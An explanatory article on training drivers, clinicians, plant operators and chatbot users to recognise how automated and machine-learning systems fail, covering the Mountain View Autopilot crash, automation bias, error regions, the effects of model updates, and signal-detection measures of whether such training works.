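# Training drivers, clinicians, operators and other non-experts to understand how AI systems fail

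## Who are these users, and why does it matter that they understand how AI fails?

Training in how AI systems fail is a form of safety education for people who use an AI system but did not build it. It draws on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its basic unit is the *failure mode*, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong under conditions that someone can describe. One example is a lane-keeping system losing its lane wherever the paint has worn away. The term excludes one-off glitches that nobody can explain, because nobody can teach users when to expect them.

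The users who matter most here differ in how much of the work they still do. Drivers of partly automated cars hand over steering and speed but still have to watch the road and notice, sometimes within a second or two, when the car is heading somewhere it should not. Clinicians mostly use AI as *decision support*, software that gives a professional an alert, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. A doctor who reads a risk score in a patient's record still chooses the treatment, and so has to notice when the score is wrong for that patient. Operators in the control room of a refinery or power station supervise automatic controllers that hold temperatures, pressures and flows at set values, and are there to step in when a controller, sensor or alarm fails.

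The fourth group is the public. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice controls only what they ask and what they do with the answer. They have to catch false statements in fluent prose, often on a subject they asked about because they did not know it. Usually no employer trains them or checks their work.

In all four settings, the user is the last check on the machine. A user who has no idea where the errors fall can check everything, which loses most of the system's benefit, or check a few cases at random. Knowing how the system fails lets people focus on the cases where errors are likely. Intuition is a poor substitute, because machine-learning systems often fail on cases that a person would find easy.

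### Who is responsible in a "self-driving" car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Levels of Automation*, a one-page table from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the scale in plain words. At Level 2 (*partial driving automation*), the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver is fully responsible and must monitor the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system handles all of the driving, but the driver must stay available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and the person inside is a passenger.

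The levels describe how the driving task is divided between the driver and the car, not how well the car drives, so a Level 2 car that goes for weeks without a mistake is still at Level 2. In its chart of the levels, SAE (2022) tells the person in the driver's seat "you are driving" whenever the features of Levels 0 to 2 are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The reason is technical as well as legal. Level 2 features can perform only part of the driving task, so a driver has to perform the rest and supervise the features, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, explained in its report on a fatal Tesla crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The NTSB lists understanding the automation's limitations among the driver's duties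 at Level 2, so the role requires some kind of learning, whether or not anyone provides it.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known car system with "self-driving" in its name, is still Level 2, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Waymo, by contrast, runs Level 4 cars in mapped areas, with no human driver. The 95% is the estimate of one Uber driver in San Francisco, who remains responsible for every mile. In Europe, Tesla now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving because Germany called the old name misleading, but it kept that name in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings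 call* (Lambert, 2026). For now, its fine print requires an attentive driver, and one of its advertisements features a driver who is 93. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) raises the possibility that the drivers who most need such help may be the least able to supervise it.

### Terms for the ways in which supervision fails

A *mental model* is a user's idea of what a system does, when it works and when it does not. A driver who believes that the car will brake for any large object has the wrong mental model if the system recognises only other vehicles.

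*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself, as when a nurse sees a low risk score and skips an examination she would otherwise have made. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from the system, for example when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software mistakenly recommended. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when a control-room operator overlooks a rising tank level because no alarm has sounded.

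*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who checks a controller once a shift is complacent if it drifts out of range every hour, but checking a very reliable system only occasionally can be sensible. *Appropriate reliance*, which training is meant to produce, is accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A ward doctor shows it by acting on an infection alert for most patients and overriding it for the one whose racing pulse has another cause.

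### The Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, an Apple software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system whose Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier, and he died. The NTSB reconstructed the crash and what he had known beforehand.

His owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limitations of Autopilot's features. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to accept an on-screen notice that the feature did not make the car autonomous, that they must keep their hands on the wheel, and that the feature was unsuitable for highways with absent, faded or ambiguous lane markings. A shorter reminder appeared each time they turned Autosteer on. His family could not recall whether he had any training in the features, though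 his wife remembered that he knew about keeping his hands on the wheel. He watched YouTube videos about Autopilot in his spare time and belonged to an owners' group on Facebook.

He also knew about this fault. Family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had repeatedly steered his car left at one interchange, towards the wedge of unused pavement (the "gore") between the highway and an exit lane. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's logs had no GPS positions, but investigators used his daily routine to identify two such episodes, on February 27 and March 19. Both times, the system detected his hands on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

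On March 23 he did not steer back. About six seconds and 560 feet before impact, Autosteer turned the car into the gore, where one of the painted edge lines had faded. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to speed up towards the 75 mph he had set. It was travelling at about 71 mph when it struck a crash cushion that an earlier accident had wrecked. He did not brake or steer. No collision warning sounded, because Tesla had designed the warning to recognise vehicles, not roadside hardware. His phone's logs showed a strategy game in the foreground, and the same game had been active during his drive to work every day that week. The investigators could not establish whether he was holding the phone.

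Autopilot monitored the driver only by measuring the turning force of his hands on the wheel, and in those traffic conditions it allowed three minutes without any before the first alert. He received two visual alerts and one audible alert earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed the ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor and ruled out unfamiliarity with the car or the road.

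The driver's mental model was correct, at least about this spot, but he was complacent anyway. Better information about the fault would probably not have saved him, because he had found it himself. In the two earlier episodes, though, he caught the fault quickly when his hands were on the wheel. A single case cannot show how often drivers who know about a fault still fail to pay attention, but disengaged drivers were a critical factor in all four Autopilot crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019.

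Psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review that the NTSB cites. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring. They found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. These conclusions are discouraging for anyone designing a course, but much of the evidence came from aviation and laboratory tasks, and "training" covers everything from a printed warning to hours in a simulator.

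### Why better automation makes the supervisor's job harder

The idea behind this field comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants. Its starting point is that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are, broadly, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

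Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it both get harder as the system improves. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Something is usually wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over, so they need more skill than average and have less time. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve what they use often, and that they develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. On this account, classroom theory mostly won't stick without practical exercises. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

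Someone taking over from an automated system also needs to know what is happening at the time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge, and a driver has much less time to gain it than a plant operator. NHTSA's defect investigators, whose work the NTSB cites, found that most crash events leave less than three seconds to detect the danger and react.

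Monitoring an automated process is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

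This leads to Bainbridge's "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Where alarms are frequent, she noted, operators get practice through their daily work. She also pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

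Her paper is an argument with scattered evidence, and it concerns controllers whose rules an engineer could in principle read. Her points about skill fade should apply to machine learning with little change. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software practitioner's blog, applies her points to staff who monitor AI agents doing white-collar work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied the argument to their own profession. They used "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and asked whether the discipline's standard remedies, including training, do this.

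Users can rely on automation too little as well as too much. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *use*, the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, from misuse, disuse, and abuse. *Misuse* is overreliance, which causes monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how that affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

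The false alarms that lead to disuse often come from ignoring how rare the condition is. Suppose a ward alarm catches 90% of patients with some complication and also goes off for 10% of those without it. If 10 patients in 1,000 have the complication, the alarm finds 9 of them and sounds for 99 others, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine. A nurse who begins to ignore it is right that most of its alarms are false, but she will sooner or later ignore a genuine one.

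Training that only urges caution could therefore replace too much trust with too little. The goal is *calibrated* trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Trust should also be *specific*, meaning that users trust particular functions and modes rather than the machine as a whole.

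Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and the effort of switching a system on also affect reliance, so a lesson can correct what people believe about a system without changing how they use it.

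## What does a user need to understand about a machine-learning system?

To improve how users rely on a system, a lesson needs to teach them how to control it and how its model can be wrong. A manual can cover the controls thoroughly and still leave out the model's errors.

### Knowing the controls

To understand the controls, users first need to know the system's *mode*, meaning which functions are on. A driver who thinks the car is steering when only its speed control is on will drift out of the lane, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Users also need to know the system's *authority*, meaning what it can do without a person's approval. One hospital program may only suggest a dose, while another enters the order unless a doctor cancels it. Finally, users need to know how to override the system and which functions keep running afterwards. In some cars, turning the wheel stops the automatic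 steering but not the speed control.

Users also have to know what the system does at its limits. A driving system has an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Outside those conditions, a system may fail to switch on, hand back control with a warning, or keep operating. Autopilot kept operating at Mountain View despite the faded edge line.

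Following research on system safety, *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) defines user control as the ability to deliberately influence, override or intervene in a system's behaviour. It cites evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, are better at overriding it than drivers who know only how to operate it. The makers of such a system can write down its logic because they chose it, but nobody chooses where a machine-learning model will be wrong, so someone has to find that out by testing.

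### How machine-learning models go wrong

Conventional automation usually fails because a part breaks or because a stated rule meets a case its author did not foresee. If a controller overfills a tank, the cause may be a stuck float, which a technician can replace. Or the controller may be correctly following a rule to open a valve whenever the reading falls below 60%, while foam makes the sensor misread the level. Either way, an engineer can usually trace the fault and tell operators when to expect it. A machine-learning model can be wrong even when every part works. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, and engineers can seldom turn those numbers into a rule of the form "wrong when X". The difference is one of degree, since conventional systems with many interacting rules also surprise their operators.

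Users can need different lessons even for two models with the same design. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 practitioners at start-ups, public bodies and other organisations with limited resources. They note that training the same model several times on the same data produces different defects. Large technology companies commonly train several versions and deploy the best one, but only one of the interviewees' organisations did this, and another could not afford to. Hopkins and Booth also found developers leaving responsibility to downstream users and domain experts, which would be easier to defend if those people knew what to look for.

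*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it now receives. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The program learns whatever separates the two animals in photographs, perhaps the texture of their fur. Cartoons have flat colours without that texture, so the program's answers become unreliable on pictures that a small child would find easy. In this kind of shift, called *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same.

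Shift is often harder to see than this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. When the model is used in a phone app, recordings from people's phone microphones may no longer resemble the training data. Users can learn to ask whether a case resembles the training data, but only if someone has told them what that data contained.

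Models do not reliably signal shift, and they can make *confident errors without warning*. A typical classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Many programs show the largest of these as the model's confidence. If a cat-or-dog program receives a picture of a fox, it still has to divide 100% between cat and dog, and it may well give 97% to dog. That percentage reflects only how dog compares with cat, not whether the picture shows either animal. Low confidence is often a useful sign of trouble, but high confidence does not mean that a case can safely go unchecked.

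Models also learn *shortcuts*, features that go along with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with why it is right. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, who have pneumonia more often than others. Pictures from the portable machine look slightly different, so the model can score well by recognising the machine. It then fails on bedridden patients with healthy lungs and on pneumonia patients who walked to the X-ray room. Testing it on more pictures from the same hospital won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too, so a run of correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

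Another failure mode is *worse performance for some groups*, often because the training data contained few examples of them. Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a program that checks photographs of moles is right for 97% of light-skinned patients and 77% of dark-skinned patients, and 90% of the patients in its test were light-skinned. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.77, or 95%. A doctor who knows only that figure will not expect the program to be wrong for nearly one in four of her dark-skinned patients. Users learn even less from chatbots' headline scores. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, could mean to an everyday user, and calls for simplified summaries of expected performance.

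Language models also produce *invented content*. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Academic references have a predictable form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, so a model can write a convincing one whether or not the article exists. It writes true and false references in the same confident style, so users can't tell them apart by tone. Puppart and Aru (2025) point out in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* that this style may lead users to accept false statements.

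Some users work out such patterns for themselves. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes more than 80 sessions with the chatbot Claude. Its author already knew that language models fabricate citations, fail at simple maths and lose track of earlier instructions, and began naming other mistakes that recurred in predictable circumstances. The author felt that this made them a better user. That is one person's impression, but it fits what experiments have found about learning a system's errors.

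### Which errors can people learn?

A user needs to know which cases to check on a particular system, and a list of failure modes does not tell them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the idea of an *error boundary*, a function f that is true for inputs on which the system is correct and false for those on which it is wrong. Accuracy measures how often the system is correct, but not which inputs it gets wrong. The user's mental model is another function, m, which is true for the inputs on which the user trusts the system. In these terms, training tries to bring m close to f.

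To see how much this matters, suppose that a model is right on 90% of cases and a user working alone is right on 80%. Suppose also that all of the model's errors fall in one recognisable group, in which it is always wrong. The user accepts its answers everywhere else and takes over in that group. Together they reach

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98,

or 98%, although neither could do better than 90% alone.

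Now suppose that the errors cannot be told apart in advance. If the user takes over a share q of the cases, chosen without any clue to where the errors are, the pair's accuracy is

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.80 × q = 0.90 − 0.10q.

This is highest when q is zero. A conscientious user who redoes half the cases lowers it to 85%. The user may still notice an answer that looks absurd, but no rule about when to take over can do better than accepting every answer.

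The 98% is optimistic. An *error region* is a group of cases, describable in advance, on which a model is wrong unusually often, and a real one will normally include some cases that the model gets right. If the errors are spread over a group twice as large, so that the model is right on half of it, the pair's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 96%. The cases that the model gets wrong may also be hard for people. If the user gets only 40% of the original group right, the pair's accuracy is 94%.

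Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test what people can learn. Players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The game assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

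On average, players learned, though not smoothly. In one game, the AI, called Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. One player learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. The player later made another mistake on a small red circle, and only after that started treating all small circles alike. Most of this player's mistakes came before round 45.

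Players earned more when Marvin's errors had a simpler boundary, marked by one two-feature combination, such as red and square, rather than two such combinations. They generally did worse as the number of visible features grew, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects in a group and never outside it, players still improved with time, although the extra randomness made the group harder to learn. But a few scattered errors outside the group were enough to hide the pattern. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the group and 15% of everything else, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The pattern was still worth learning, since advice on an object in the group was more than five times as likely to be wrong, and accepting advice outside the group still earned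 a cent on average.

The experiment probably overstates people's ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. The a task used coloured shapes, which are simpler than patients or traffic. The players could also see all the features that defined the error group, whereas a doctor and a model often have different information. The doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, while the model has the latest laboratory results. An error that depends on something the doctor cannot see will look random to her, even if it follows a strict pattern.

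Players also found out after every round whether they had been right, whereas many real users find out late or never. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on how people rely on a model in that situation. Reliance depended significantly on how much the model agreed with people on tasks where they were confident of their own answers. Such agreement is a poor guide to the model's accuracy if the model and the user tend to make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to tell users about an error region instead of leaving them to find it.

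*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined whether real models have error regions worth teaching. It sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required and looked for skills with an *error ratio* (wrong answers divided by right ones) of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of all its errors, a share called *coverage*. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, with coverage of 11.2%.

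A user who could spot every problem that tests GPT-4o's one weak skill would therefore still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of its errors on these problems. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that teachable groups may become scarcer as models improve. Stringham and colleagues may have missed some groups, though, because they used categories that teachers had already drawn up, and algorithms that search for error regions may find others. Stringham and colleagues also excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although a group on which a model always fails is the easiest kind to teach.

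Researchers still have little other evidence. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI errors.

### How an update can undo what users have learned

Users learn about the errors of one version of a model, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. If they are a tenth of her patients and account for all the errors, the new version is wrong about one in five of them. Her experience with the old version leads her to trust these predictions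 when she should check them.

In the same game, players had 150 rounds with Marvin, and an update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, for example by narrowing the error group from blue squares to small blue squares, and their scores rose. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

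Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets improved overall performance every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Multiplying the data by 25 is a drastic update, so routine updates may introduce fewer new errors.

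Developers can limit the damage during training. A training algorithm normally minimises a *loss*, L, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λD,

where D is the new model's loss on only those cases that the old model got right. A larger λ makes new errors more costly. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but that high compatibility could make the model noticeably worse. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the loss to individual users, since only errors on the cases a person actually meets will upset that person's expectations. This improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

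An update can also make a language model worse at some questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Qwen model answered the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, but its successor answered the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give this as an example of a *negative flip*, a right answer that becomes wrong after an update. On one set of programming problems, they counted between 17 and 40 negative flips per update, out of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved. The new model's confidence helped to predict flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but no signal worked best for every task and update, so developers cannot easily give users a list of what has got worse. The models were fairly small and were not allowed to reason at length before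 answering, so the rates may not hold for the largest chatbots.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) reduced negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by up to 40% by training a small add-on to the new model. For each token, the add-on learns to imitate the new model if its own prediction is already correct, and the old model otherwise. They also argue that consistency has value even when both versions are wrong, because users may have worked out ways to cope with a familiar mistake.

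These methods reduce the number of new errors but do not eliminate them. A lesson about a model's errors should therefore specify the model version and be rechecked after each update. Lessons about the controls stay accurate longer because most model updates do not change the controls.

### How much theory does a user need?

There is only weak evidence that general knowledge of how models work helps people catch errors, and one experiment suggests that it hinders them. Such knowledge is attractive because it would still apply after updates and across different systems.

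Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generates its suggestions and how instructions change them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the assistant. Two of every five suggestions contained a *planted error*, a spelling or grammar mistake inserted to test whether the user would catch it.

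People who had seen the longer video understood the system better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more language errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people too confident in it.

The result should be replicated before anyone builds a course on it. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant being faulty, compared with 11% for those who had learned how it worked. In the main experiment, 42% of the group that watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, although native language had no significant effect in the analysis. The additional material in the longer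 video explained how the assistant produced text but did not cover how it went wrong.

Teaching people about a system's limitations does not guarantee success either. Puppart and Aru gave 19 Estonian secondary-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, while 17 others read only a brief introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong on four of them. Those who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The full-text group also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made students generally more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. The students felt better informed about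 how ChatGPT works, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

Narrower messages have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short written warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Practice may help too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop that covered how language models work and fail and included practice in judging answers and improving questions. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot on science problems, some of which came with a suggested question that left out important information. When pupils used one of these poor questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, against 28% for the others. The school assigned whole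 classes, not individual pupils, to the workshop, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the theory and the practice.

None of these experiments directly compared teaching how a model works with teaching when it fails. Together, they suggest that theory helps when it lets a user predict an error. For example, a driver who knows what adaptive cruise control responds to can work out what it will miss. Knowing that a program filters its suggestions before displaying them, however, does not help a user predict grammatical errors in them. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of how people use machine-learning advice, likewise recommends selected, relevant information rather than more information. By that standard, a chatbot user needs to know that a language model writes by predicting likely text, because this is a reason to look up every reference the chatbot gives.

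## How can one tell whether training has worked?

Studies of training measure six kinds of outcome. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, they are whether users liked the course, whether they pass a test on it, how much they say they trust the system, how they respond when the system makes a planted error, how they behave in real use, and whether fewer people are harmed. The weaker measures are cheaper and quicker, so researchers often use them in place of the stronger ones.

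### From satisfaction to harm avoided

Users' satisfaction with a course is a poor guide to what they know, because they can enjoy a lively course without learning anything. People are also poor judges of their own habits. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.355 between students' perceived and measured over-reliance on AI, so their perceptions accounted for about an eighth of the variation in measured over-reliance.

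*Knowledge tests* are better if they test performance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which did so. It also points out that knowing that language models invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure. A user can pass the test and still trust the system as much as before, because in their experience it has always worked. Behaviour may not change either. In the driving study *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, showing drivers the automation's limits improved their knowledge on specific points but had little effect on how they drove in risky events.

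Trust ratings show whether attitudes have changed, but behaviour can change even when attitudes don't. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings about AI cut its persuasive effect by 48%, while trust in generative AI did not change significantly. A lower trust rating also doesn't mean better judgement. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people mock AI advice on classifying images. Those who trusted the advice more gained more from it when it was right and lost more when it was wrong. Stated intentions may not match behaviour either. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, a randomised trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, used as its main outcome whether people intended to ask ChatGPT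 health questions, not whether they did.

Of the six outcomes, *behaviour at a planted error* is the weakest that shows what users do with a wrong output. The researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can count how many each user catches. But a participant in a half-hour experiment has little else to do and may be watching for errors. Driving studies often stage a sudden malfunction, which drivers are unlikely to meet on the road, according to the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), a US report that reviewed 44 studies of driver training. That criticism is fairer for studies of Level 3 cars, which ask the driver to take over, than for studies of Level 2 cars, which can fail without warning, as the car at Mountain View did.

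*Behaviour in real use* avoids this artificiality, but often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A hospital can log how often its doctors override alerts without learning whether they overrode the right ones. Many missed errors also do no harm, because a colleague catches them or the patient recovers anyway.

*Harm avoided* is what matters, but serious harm is usually too rare to measure in a training study. Suppose that one driver in 1,000 has a serious crash each year while using a system, and that a course halves the risk. A trial would need to follow about 47,000 drivers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Crashes were not among the outcomes in the 44 studies that the National Academies reviewed. Of those studies, 29 measured how people used the systems, 23 measured knowledge, 22 measured perceptions such as ease of use, and 21 measured trust.

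### More discriminating or only more suspicious?

Training should make users more discriminating, not merely more suspicious. To tell the two apart, a study has to count what users do with right advice as well as with wrong advice. Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and that users respond to them as follows:

| | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Handled correctly (of 100) | d' |
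|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 | 4 | 84 | 1.4 |
| Course A | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1.1 |
| Course B | 14 | 5 | 89 | 2.1 |

People who take Course A catch the most errors, but their overall results are worse than those of untrained users. They reject 8 more wrong recommendations, but also 28 more right ones. A study that counted only missed errors would rank Course A above Course B.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed as a framework for studying how well people detect an AI system's errors. It separates a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (*sensitivity*) from their general readiness to object (*response bias*). Here, a *hit* is rejecting wrong advice and a *false alarm* is rejecting right advice. Sensitivity is

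d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Untrained users have a hit rate of 8/20, or 0.40, and a false-alarm rate of 4/80, or 0.05. Their d' is therefore z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4.

The idea behind the formula is that some recommendations look more suspect to the user than others, and that wrong ones look more suspect on average. The user rejects any recommendation that looks more suspect than some threshold. d' is the difference between how suspect the average wrong recommendation looks and how suspect the average right one looks, and it is zero for someone who rejects both kinds equally often. Lowering the threshold raises both rejection rates without changing d'. If Course A had only lowered the users'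 threshold until they rejected 16 wrong recommendations, they would have rejected about 23 right ones. They reject 32, so the course has also made them worse at telling the two apart.

Counting correct decisions treats missing an error and rejecting good advice as equally bad, but often they are not. Course A would still be better than no training if missing an error were more than 3.5 times as bad as rejecting good advice, as it might be for a missed tumour. But Course B leads to only two more missed errors than Course A and 27 fewer wrongly rejected recommendations, so Course A would be the better course only if missing an error were more than 13.5 times as bad.

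Some real lessons have had results closer to Course A's than to Course B's. In Puppart and Aru's experiment with Estonian students, d' calculated from the group averages was about 0.7 for those who read only the brief introduction and 0.4 for those who read the full text. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The instruction made hardly any difference. Participants who received it rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% for the others.

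Training people to recognise AI-generated images often makes them more suspicious of real ones too, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). However, the course tested in that study improved analysts' accuracy on real images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson in an experiment with 1,200 people. The lessons improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real images.

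### Other measures of appropriate reliance

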